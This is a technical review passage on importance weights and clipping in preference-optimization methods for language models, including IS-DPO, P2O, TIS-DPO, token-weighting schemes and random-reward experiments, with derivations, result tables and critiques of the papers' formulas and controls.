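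Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of the squared term with the true KL gradient on a problem with four actions, using reference probabilities $(0.5,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.3)$ and rewards $(0.5,\,1,\,0,\,0)$. For each $\beta$, they trained a policy toward the optimum and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The similarity was high at large $\beta$, but it fell quickly as $\beta$ shrank and could turn negative. It stayed high at every $\beta$ when they used importance weights.

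With one logit per action and the policy exactly at its optimum, we can calculate the similarity directly:

| $\beta$ | First action's probability | Similarity without weights | With exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | −0.05 | 1 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives the first action a probability of 3% and the reference policy gives it 50%, so a KL penalty should raise the policy's probability for that action. The unweighted squared term lowers it because the action's reward is above the reference policy's average reward of 0.35.

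The final policy can be correct even when the penalty gradient is wrong. The linear term averages over the same pairs, and under ideal conditions its error cancels the penalty's error at the optimum, so outside weights can leave the DPO solution unchanged.

### Overoptimization and the IS-DPO cap

The resulting method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\rho_w\rho_l$, where both ratios have the reference policy in the denominator, and limits the weight with a threshold $\epsilon$. Nguyen and colleagues tested it for overoptimization, in which performance falls as the policy moves further from its reference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries, and a gold reward model again supplied the labels and scored the results.

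At $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most other baselines performed best after 30% to 40% of the training data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, at a much lower KL divergence. The baseline $\chi$-PO also avoided the decline, by using a stronger penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the baselines did and performed better.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO had a win rate of 6.3% on Alpaca Eval 2, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for $\chi$-PO. Other models wrote the responses in both datasets, so the weights aren't true likelihood ratios.

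The average ratio between the trained and reference policies fell during training. With unlimited samples from the reference policy, a likelihood ratio always averages 1, so a falling average suggests that the trained policy has moved probability to responses missing from the data. If the software didn't detach the weight, training would also lower the ratios directly. Smaller weights also make the updates smaller. Nguyen and colleagues call this implicit early stopping, and it may explain much of the benefit. A DPO run with shuffled weights or a shrinking learning rate would help separate the effect of smaller updates from any correction the weights provide.

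It is also unclear how they limited the weights. The preprint's formula is

$$w=\max(\rho_w\rho_l,\ \epsilon),$$

which is a floor. It raises small weights and leaves large ones alone, while the abstract describes clipping the ratio "to a maximum value." The difference is large at their best setting, $\log\epsilon=1$, or $\epsilon\approx2.7$:

| Product of the two ratios | Weight with a floor | Weight with a cap |
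|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The reported behavior fits a cap. With a floor, every pair would keep a weight of at least 2.7 as its ratios fell. IS-DPO would then become ordinary DPO with larger steps, and the updates couldn't fade out. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a large $\epsilon$ lets a few heavily weighted samples dominate, which is a risk of a high cap. The maximum in the formula therefore looks like a misprint for a minimum, but only the code behind the experiments could confirm that.

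### Clipping a pair separately or jointly

IS-DPO weights stored labels. Pairwise methods can also generate new responses and score them with a reward model, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, did with a method called P3O. Its gradient uses the same identity as DPO's implicit penalty, with the reward in place of $h_\theta$:

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\rho(y)\rho(y')\,\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\Big].$$

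The second response acts as a baseline for the first. Only the difference between their rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, as in the Bradley-Terry model. PPO lacks this property because it has to learn the baseline separately.

The gradient is exact before clipping, and Wu and colleagues clip it in two ways. Separate clipping applies the PPO rule to each response's own ratio, treating the other response's ratio and the reward difference as constants. Joint clipping removes the gradient of the whole pair once the log-odds between the two responses have moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the favored direction. The rules can disagree about the same pair, as in these examples with $\epsilon=0.2$:

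| Ratio of better response | Ratio of worse response | Separate clipping | Joint clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | Only the worse response keeps its gradient | Both keep their gradients |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | Both keep their gradients | Neither keeps its gradient |

Joint clipping limits only the relative change, so both responses can become much more or less likely together. Neither rule caps the factor $\rho(y)\rho(y')$. If both responses have become ten times as likely, the pair has a weight of 100, and joint clipping leaves that weight unchanged.

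Wu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on dialogues and a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries. On summaries, separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward, but joint clipping gave more reward for the same KL divergence. An online version of DPO had 25% higher divergence than joint clipping at the same reward. On dialogues, GPT-4 rated the jointly clipped model's responses better than PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and better than the starting model's in 69.3%. Online DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O by the reward model's scores but 45.4% by GPT-4's ratings.

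The P3O experiments also included training without clipping. Clipping improved the trade-off between reward and divergence, especially early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. Clipping helped more at higher learning rates, as expected, because larger steps move the ratios further from 1.

### P2O and the gradient of a clamped sample

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, put a clipped ratio inside the DPO margin. Their method, P2O, takes a snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$ of the policy before each small batch and makes three updates on that batch. The ratio here is $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which compares the trained policy with its own snapshot. It is always 1 at the first update, whoever wrote the responses, so it can't correct for old data. P2O uses the smaller of two margins:

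$$\beta\big[\rho_w h_\theta(y_w)-\rho_l h_\theta(y_l)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\beta\big[\mathrm{clip}(\rho_w)\,h_\theta(y_w)-\mathrm{clip}(\rho_l)\,h_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where the clipping range is 0.85 to 1.15. Liu and colleagues state that a sample whose ratio is clamped contributes no gradient. That is true in PPO, where the ratio multiplies a constant advantage. In P2O it multiplies $h_\theta$, the log-ratio to the reference policy, which also depends on the parameters. Above the range,

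$$\nabla\big[1.15\,\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)\big]=1.15\,\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w),$$

which isn't zero. Before the common factor $\sigma(-m)$, a clamped preferred response gets 15% more push than in ordinary DPO. P2O therefore truncates a weight instead of masking the sample. The gradient formula in the paper's own appendix agrees, because it gives such a sample the clipped ratio as its weight.

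The unclamped gradient has a more serious problem. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\big[\rho\,\beta\,h_\theta\big]=\rho\,\beta\,(1+h_\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The factor $1+h_\theta$ is negative when a response is less than $1/e$, or about 37%, as likely as under the reference policy. Below that point, raising the margin means making a preferred response even less likely or a rejected one more likely. Liu and colleagues derive the factor but describe it as typically close to 1 when the policy is near its reference. In a 100-token response, an average fall of about 1% in each token's probability is enough to reverse the sign. Detaching the ratio would prevent this reversal, and a clamped sample would still have a gradient.

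They trained three models with up to 1 billion parameters on 400 pairs from each of three datasets and tested them on 100 pairs. The score is the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, with a standard error of about 5 points. A second method, PKTO, uses the same clipping but compares each response with a moving baseline, as in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters:

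| Method | Dialogues | UltraFeedback | Orca (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| KTO | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| P2O | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| PKTO | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Liu and colleagues write that P2O and PKTO consistently take the top two places, but on Orca, P2O ranks below both DPO and KTO. Every method in the table ranks fewer than half of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

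Clipping did prevent a collapse in the tests on GPT-2. The full method had a divergence from the reference policy of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.56. Without clipping, the divergence rose to about 61 and accuracy fell to 0.48. Ordinary DPO also had an accuracy of 0.56 in a similar test, with a divergence of only 1.1, so the unclipped ratio itself probably caused much of the instability that clipping prevented.

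PKTO's printed margin also has a sign error. PKTO defines the rejected response's utility, where higher is better, as the baseline minus $\beta h_\theta(y_l)$, and then subtracts this utility in the margin. Maximizing the margin would therefore raise $h_\theta(y_l)$ for the rejected response. The formula also doesn't reduce to P2O when the baseline is zero, although Liu and colleagues say it does. Adding the utility instead of subtracting it would fix both problems.

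### Offsetting ratio error with a preference model

All these methods depend on how well the weights work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, add a second source of information, a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$ that predicts how often judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. They train the policy to maximize its chance of beating the reference policy, which they take to be the policy that wrote the data. Their method estimates that chance in two steps:

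1. Sample new responses from the trained policy and let the preference model predict how often they beat the stored ones.
2. On the stored pairs, compare the model's predictions with the actual labels, weight the errors by the likelihood ratio and add them to the estimate.

Write $g$ for the true preference probability and $\hat\rho$ for the ratio that the software uses. The bias of the combined estimate is

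$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\hat\rho(y)-\rho(y)\big)\big(g(y,y')-\hat g(y,y')\big)\Big].$$

The errors in the ratio and the preference model multiply, so the bias vanishes if either error is zero, which is why statisticians call the estimate doubly robust. The estimate doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences, because $\hat g$ can be any preference model.

The formula also covers truncation. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 removes 0.3 of probability mass from the good response. Suppose this response beats a typical stored response 80% of the time and the preference model predicts 70%. The truncated ratio alone then gives a bias of $-0.3\times0.8=-0.24$, while the combined estimate has a bias of $-0.3\times0.1=-0.03$. ACER corrects for truncation in the same way, with a learned value in place of the preference model.

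Xu and colleagues clip the ratio in practice, so the protection is incomplete. The cap removes the most weight from responses that have become far more likely than they were in the data, and a preference model trained on old pairs is least reliable on those same responses. The method needs no new human labels, but unlike WPO and IS-DPO, it has to generate new text during training. It also uses GRPO's KL estimator, $k_3$, which is biased when used in the loss, and the preference model does not correct that bias.

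## Experiments that weight individual tokens

A pair-level weight applies equally to every token in a response, even though a rejected answer may be mostly correct. Several methods therefore give tokens their own weights inside the DPO margin. These weights also change each token's effective beta, so a higher score may come from picking out the right tokens or only from a different regularization strength.

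### How TIS-DPO builds its weights

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents its token weights as importance sampling from the preference dataset $D$ toward an ideal dataset $D^*$, in which the next token has the same expected reward $R^*$ whatever text came before it. The paper argues that wide variation in token rewards makes the preferred response more likely to have a lower average token reward than the rejected one. But its bound on that probability depends on the range of the rewards, and equal expected rewards don't narrow the range. For example, equal numbers of tokens worth 10 and −10 have the same expected reward as tokens that are all worth zero.

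Among all distributions with expected reward $R^*$, they choose the one closest to the data in KL divergence:

$$D^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{D(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{w_t},\qquad w_t=k\,e^{\mu r_t}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's reward, $\mu$ controls how strongly the weight depends on it, and $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since nobody knows the token rewards, the method estimates them from two contrasting language models, $\pi^+$, which favors good tokens, and $\pi^-$, which favors bad ones. The estimate $\hat r_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ give the token after the same text, and the weight is

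$$w_t=k\exp\big(\mu\;\mathrm{clamp}(\hat r_t,\,-0.5,\;1.5)\big).$$

The clamp moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. With $k=1$, weights lie between 0.61 and 4.5 in preferred responses, where $\mu=1$, and between 0.22 and 1.6 in rejected ones, where $\mu=-1$.

Liu and colleagues obtain the two models in three ways. They prompt one model to be harmless and then harmful, fine-tune one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones, or train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. The loss is then

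$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_th_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_t w_th_t(y_l)-\eta\Big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the difference between the two responses' weighted KL divergences, summed over positions. Training treats the weights as constants.

### What the weights correct

Liu and colleagues describe the resulting optimization as unbiased. If the weights are exact, multiplying by $1/w_t$ does turn averages over $D$ into averages over $D^*$. But $D^*$ is a constructed distribution, not the trained policy. The method would still give unequal weights to responses the trained policy had just generated, so it doesn't correct for off-policy data.

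The method's weights don't produce the ideal dataset either. Suppose a good token has a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and the good token appears 73% of the time in preferred responses and 27% in rejected ones. With $\mu=1$ for preferred responses and $\mu=-1$ for rejected ones, it appears 50% of the time in both target distributions. The two targets then have the same expected reward, although Liu and colleagues say the preferred target's should be higher. Different contexts also need different values of $\mu$ to reach the same $R^*$, but the method uses a constant. If the good token appears 90% of the time in preferred responses in another context, $\mu=1$ reduces that to 77% instead of 50%.

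Two further steps lead from this reweighting to the DPO loss. The reinforcement-learning objective multiplies each token's advantage by $1/w_t$. The derivation then draws tokens from the trained policy instead of the dataset but keeps the factor, which no longer converts one distribution into the other. It also assumes that $w_t$ depends only on the position, although by definition it depends on the token's reward. Under that assumption, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q_t/(w_t\beta)}$, where $Q_t$ is the value of choosing the token. Solving for the value gives

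$$Q_t=w_t\beta\,\big(h_t^*+\log Z_t\big),$$

where $h_t^*$ is the token's log-ratio between the best policy and the reference policy, and $Z_t$ is the normalizing constant. The inverse weight in the first objective has become a direct weight in the DPO margin, where it multiplies beta.

If both responses open with the same words, the log-ratios of those words cancel in DPO. In TIS-DPO, the opposite signs of $\mu$ give a shared token with an estimated log-ratio of $s$ a weight of $e^s$ in one response and $e^{-s}$ in the other. Ignoring $\eta$, the net weight is $e^s-e^{-s}$, which is 2.35 at $s=1$ and −1.04 at $s=-0.5$. Training therefore pushes the policy toward tokens that $\pi^+$ favors even where the two responses agree. This resembles distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, more than importance sampling.

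### Safety results and ablations

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH, then tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. These are the percentages of responses that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe:

| Method | Llama, PKU | Llama, HH | Mistral, PKU | Mistral, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
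| PPO | 78.7 | 71.2 | 84.3 | 65.0 |
| TIS-DPO, prompted models | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

GPT-4 preferred the last version to DPO in 79% to 85% of comparisons. Helpfulness scores barely changed on PKU-SafeRLHF and rose somewhat on Anthropic-HH. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, both versions with trained contrasting models beat the baselines at every sampling temperature, as judged by GPT-4.

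At least some of the published scores may be copying errors, because they are identical for different methods. The two versions with trained models have the same safety rates on Anthropic-HH for both base models. For Llama, the prompted version also matches TDPO, a DPO variant with token-level KL terms, on all eight measures other than win rate.

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Training two contrasting models makes TIS-DPO use about three times as much computation as DPO, but training with DPO for three epochs raised Llama's safety rate on PKU-SafeRLHF only to 79.8%. When Liu and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels, TIS-DPO's safety rate also fell less than DPO's, from 96.7% to 93.2% compared with 74.4% to 65.2%.

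Setting every weight to 1 lowered the safety rate to 74.9%, about the same as DPO, while removing $\eta$ lowered it only to 95.3%. Random weights lowered it to 21%, but that control is hard to interpret because the weights were reportedly drawn between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. About a quarter of them would then have been negative and pushed their tokens in the wrong direction.

The clamp ablation is more informative:

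| Clamp on the log-ratio | Weights in preferred responses | Safe responses | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.61 to 4.5 | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| −1 to 2 | 0.37 to 7.4 | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| −2 to 4 | 0.14 to 55 | 95.8% | 78.4% |
| −4 to 8 | 0.02 to 2,981 | 91.8% | 69.4% |

A wider clamp follows the formula more closely, so it should reduce bias relative to the stated target if the estimated rewards are exact. Performance fell with the wider clamp, which could be due to higher variance or errors in the estimated rewards. The model still beat DPO comfortably with weights near 3,000, so the exact size of a weight seems to matter less than which tokens get large weights.

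Another ablation halves or doubles $k$. Since $k$ multiplies every weight, this is in effect a search over beta. The safety rate stayed above 95%, so TIS-DPO's result doesn't depend on a finely tuned overall scale. But $k$ scales the weights of preferred and rejected responses alike, so the ablation doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from giving preferred tokens larger weights than rejected ones.

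### Gradients, attention and probability ranks

Later methods take their weights from other sources, with very different ranges:

| Method | Source of the weights | Range or scale |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO | Sensitivity of the final prediction, mixed with a bell curve | Sum to 1 over a response |
| AttentionPO | The model's attention while judging the pair | Average 1, with peaks around 33 |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between token gradients and preferred responses | 0.27 to 0.73 for rejected tokens, 1 for preferred |
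| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities within a batch | 1.1 to 2.0 |

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO. To weight tokens, the method measures how sensitive the largest output score at the end of a response is to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. It then mixes the result with a bell curve that favors the middle of the response, which language models tend to neglect. The sensitivity reflects how much a token influences the next token, not necessarily how much it influenced a judge's preference. TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss that pulls newly generated text toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

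Huang and colleagues' AttentionPO uses attention to set the weights in their token-weighted objective, TwDPO. They show the reference model both responses and ask for the letter of the better one. A token's weight is the last layer's attention from that letter to the token, averaged over attention heads and over both orders of the responses. The first token of a response receives a lot of attention whatever it is, so they reset its weight to the average.

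The resulting weights are very uneven. In one dataset, where preferred responses average 269 tokens, the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 4.8. The formula given earlier for separate, equally sensitive parameters implies that reaching a given margin with these weights changes the whole response's log-ratio about 1/24 as much as it would with equal weights.

Such uneven weights also make the paper's optimality guarantee uninformative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum of their objective is intractable. The objective averages over responses from the policy, but its weighted log-probabilities correspond to a different distribution, so the usual DPO argument doesn't apply. They show instead that their solution is near the optimum if the weights are nearly uniform. Their guarantee is a bound on the total variation distance, which can't exceed 1. If the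 largest weight is 33 and responses average 269 tokens, the bound is below 1 only if every token's log-probability is within 0.00003 of its reference value.

There is also reason to doubt that the weights work by identifying what the judge compared. Attention from the first and last layers gave better results than attention from the middle layers. In the first layer, the verdict token hasn't yet received any information from the responses, so its attention can't reflect a judgment of their quality.

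*GAW-PO* asks instead which rejected tokens are safe to penalize. It computes the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely and takes its dot product with the gradient of the preferred response, and also with the average gradient of all preferred responses. A large positive value means that penalizing the token would undo useful learning. With $s_t$ as the larger of the two products, the weight is

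$$w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big).$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every rejected token loses at least 27% of its ordinary DPO weight.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, are concerned with wrong labels. They define bias as the gap between the gradient on noisy labels and the gradient on clean ones. Minimizing an upper bound on it gives low weights to tokens with large gradients in pairs whose labels are likely to be wrong. Since computing those gradients is expensive, PORT compares the tokens at position $t$ in the two responses by their probability ranks within the batch, $F_{w,t}$ for the preferred response and $F_{l,t}$ for the rejected one:

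$$w_t=1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}.$$

The rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variance. The theory requires the weights to average 1, but PORT drops that condition, and all its weights exceed 1. It therefore raises every token's effective beta as well as changing the tokens' relative influence. The weights also favor positions where the model already assigns a higher probability to the preferred token than to the rejected one. That helps when the model is right and the label is wrong, but not when the label would have corrected the model.

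ConfPO selects tokens by the model's own confidence. Excluding a token from the margin gives it a weight of zero, which removes both its training signal and its penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

### Comparisons with DPO on the same data

Huang and colleagues tested AttentionPO, DPO and their own run of TI-DPO on two versions of Llama 3 8B. The first started from supervised fine-tuning and learned from other models' responses, while the second was Meta's instruction-tuned model and learned from its own. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, the MT-Bench score out of 10 and the Arena-Hard win rate:

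| Method | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.2 / 5.47 / 9.9 | 33.6 / 6.78 / 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 / 6.54 / 38.5 | 49.0 / 6.73 / 54.0 |
| TI-DPO | 9.9 / 5.29 / 10.1 | 35.4 / 6.80 / 38.7 |
| AttentionPO | 21.6 / 6.52 / 49.7 | 60.8 / 7.19 / 52.1 |

AttentionPO scored about 11 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard for the fine-tuned model. For the instruction-tuned model, it scored about 12 points higher on AlpacaEval and also did better on MT-Bench. It scored slightly below DPO on the other three measures. TI-DPO's low scores are weak evidence against it, because DPO used hyperparameters from an earlier search and TI-DPO did not. TDPO, which also didn't use hyperparameters from that search, scored almost as low.

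They also derived weights by asking the model to split each response into parts and score each part from 1 to 5. These weights raised the instruction-tuned model's Arena-Hard win rate to 61.4%, but did worse than attention-based weights on the other two benchmarks. Many of the model's scoring reports were unusable, so this run trained on about 10,000 pairs for five epochs instead of about 60,000 for one.

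*GAW-PO* compares several token-weighting methods on Olmo 3 7B with 209,000 preference pairs. The average scores over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge were 41.0 for DPO, 40.9 for TI-DPO without its triplet loss, 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 42.0 for GAW-PO. GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's.

TIS-DPO improved results only slightly here, whereas its safety gains in the original experiments were large. The difference may arise partly because these benchmarks don't measure safety. This implementation also normalized the weights within each response, which should reduce the imbalance between preferred and rejected responses. If that imbalance caused much of the original improvement, normalizing would remove that part of the gain.

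Zhu and colleagues tested PORT on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with preference labels, after flipping 30% of the labels. GPT win rates rose from 56.8% with DPO to 67.6% with PORT for Llama 2 7B, and from 46.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3 4B. SamS, which chooses whole pairs to train on, reached 64.8% and 53.8%, so token weights had no clear advantage on Qwen3 4B. On Anthropic-HH, PORT's safety rate fell from 56% to 53% as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, while DPO's fell from 45% to 38%. The paper also gives GPT win rates for those runs, but they shouldn't count as independent evidence because all of them lie within about 0.1 points of a straight-line function of the rounded safety rates.

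### Separating token selection from scale

*GAW-PO* reports the most useful controls, from a search over $\beta$ with equal learning rates. DPO did best near $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where its average reached 47.8, nearly 6 points above its score at 0.1. This difference is much larger than GAW-PO's 1-point advantage over DPO in the main comparison.

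At $\beta=0.002$, the researchers replaced the weights on rejected tokens with a constant of 0.489, their average, or with random numbers between 0 and 1. They also tried a variant of GAW-PO that groups the preferred gradients into two clusters. Separating HumanEval+, a coding test, from the other ten benchmarks gives:

| Weights on rejected tokens | HumanEval+ | Average of the other ten | Average of all 11 |
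|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 75.4 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| GAW-PO, two clusters | 63.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 |
| Constant | 62.4 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| Random | 53.9 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

A constant weight contains no information about individual tokens, yet it prevented the collapse seen with DPO, probably because it weights the two responses unequally. If the log-ratios of both responses fall by 10, DPO's margin doesn't change, but with a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response the margin falls by $5.1\beta$, which raises the loss.

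GAW-PO still beat the constant by 2.1 points, which is the best evidence here that choosing tokens helps. More than half of that difference comes from HumanEval+, where the two-cluster variant scored about the same as the constant. On the other ten benchmarks, the advantage was 1 point.

The random control is less informative because its weights range from 0 to 1, while GAW-PO's stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Its lower score could come from this wider spread, which shuffling GAW-PO's own weights would avoid. Both controls also used the beta at which GAW-PO did best, and a constant weight might do better at another value.

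With equal weights, TwDPO is ordinary DPO, so the tuned DPO baseline in Huang and colleagues' comparison is a control with uniform weights and its own hyperparameters. This control doesn't show whether the same attention weights would work as well if assigned to the wrong tokens. In PORT, setting the coefficient 0.3 to zero would give every token a weight of 1.5, which is DPO with a 50% larger beta. The main comparisons don't include that run.

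A fair control for TIS-DPO would replace the token weights with two constants, the average weight of preferred tokens and the average weight of rejected tokens, and retune beta. A second control would shuffle the real weights within each response. Distilling $\pi^+$ directly into the policy would test whether the weights add anything beyond what the contrasting models already learned.

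## Random-reward experiments on clipping

Shuffling token weights tests whether a method depends on what its weights measure, and randomizing rewards tests the same thing for the reward. Researchers replace each response's score with a coin flip and train as usual. The flips contain no information about the responses, so the true average gradient is zero, and any consistent change in the model must come from the algorithm. The experiments in this section used mathematics problems, where an automatic checker normally supplies the reward, rather than human preferences.

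### A reward with nothing to teach

Suppose the advantage $A$ averages zero and is independent of the response. For any weight $w$ that doesn't depend on the advantage,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=0.$$

This holds for old responses and inexact ratios, and also for truncated ones. PPO clipping is different because the gradients it removes depend on the sign of the advantage. Let $a$ be the average of $\max(A,0)$, which equals the average of $\max(-A,0)$. Averaged over random rewards, a token with ratio $u$ contributes

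$$\begin{cases}+a\,u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta & u<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & 1-\epsilon\le u\le1+\epsilon\\ -a\,u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta & u>1+\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

PPO clipping keeps only the penalties when the probability ratio is above the upper limit, and only the rewards when it is below the lower limit. Experiments with random rewards can therefore detect the bias from PPO clipping, but not the bias from ordinary truncation, even if that bias is large with real rewards.

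Even when the average gradient is zero, individual runs can drift because each batch pushes the model in a random direction. This noise can also change the average outcome. For example, if a policy chooses response A 90% of the time and A's logit rises or falls by 1 with equal chance, the probability of A becomes 0.96 or 0.77, which averages 0.86 instead of 0.90. A fair test therefore needs several random seeds and a control without clipping.

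### The gains on Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models generally didn't benefit from random rewards.

Part of the explanation is the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. One of the OLMo models wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it,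 so strengthening the same habit wouldn't help.

To test whether clipping caused the change, Shao and colleagues switched it off in the software. In other runs, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch got only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. Runs with clipping improved consistently across seeds, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average. With clipping switched off in the software, individual runs varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. The one-update runs were steadier, but they made one-eighth as many updates and so had less opportunity to drift. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but they attribute the effect to clipping in the abstract of the 2026 revision.

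The gain depends heavily on the baseline. Putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as random-reward training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat what prompting alone achieves. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

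Memorized test questions may also have contributed to the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on calculation problems that couldn't have leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that activate memorized answers, but it classifies questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, so it partly assumes its conclusion.

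### What a 20% limit allows

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a positive advantage stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20% of its starting value. This allows an increase of 0.1 for a token that starts at 0.5, which is 50 times the 0.002 allowed for a token that starts at 0.01. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping never stops the probability from rising.

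The limits reset with each batch. If a token's probability rose exactly to its upper limit every time, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5.

Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favors tokens that were already likely. Their gradient formula alone doesn't establish this, because it also includes an upward push on unlikely tokens whose probability has fallen too far. For a token that had a probability of 0.02 in the sampling policy, the average push is downward with a weight of $1.5a$ if the probability has risen to 0.03, and upward with a weight of $0.5a$ if it has fallen to 0.01. The stronger downward push suggests that the upper limit should matter more, but the outcome also depends on how often tokens cross each limit.

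### The two limits and entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues analyze this balance through entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The entropy $H$ is the average surprise, $-\log\pi_\theta$, of the next token. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), one of the two versions of their result for random rewards is, for a small update,

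$$\Delta H\approx\kappa\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is positive. The trained policy chooses a token below the lower limit with probability $p_{\text{low}}$, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of those tokens. The other pair describes tokens above the upper limit. If the tokens beyond both limits are more surprising than average, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

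This is likely in a pretrained model, which usually concentrates its probability on one token. If a policy gives one token 95% and another 5%, its entropy is 0.2, while the unlikely token has a surprise of 3.0. A model with freshly initialized weights spreads its probability almost evenly, and clipping had little effect on its entropy.

To prove the signs, Park and colleagues assume that each position has a dominant token and that the policy has just taken one step on a sample of that token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's, the dominant token must have a probability of about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token reached 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore doesn't cover many of the positions where the model is undecided, which contribute most of its entropy.

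The experiments agree with the theory even outside those conditions. Averaged over three seeds with random rewards, tightening the upper limit lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 20%, entropy fell. It also fell in Llama and OLMo models, which suggests clipping has a similar effect across model families, even though only some of them become more accurate.

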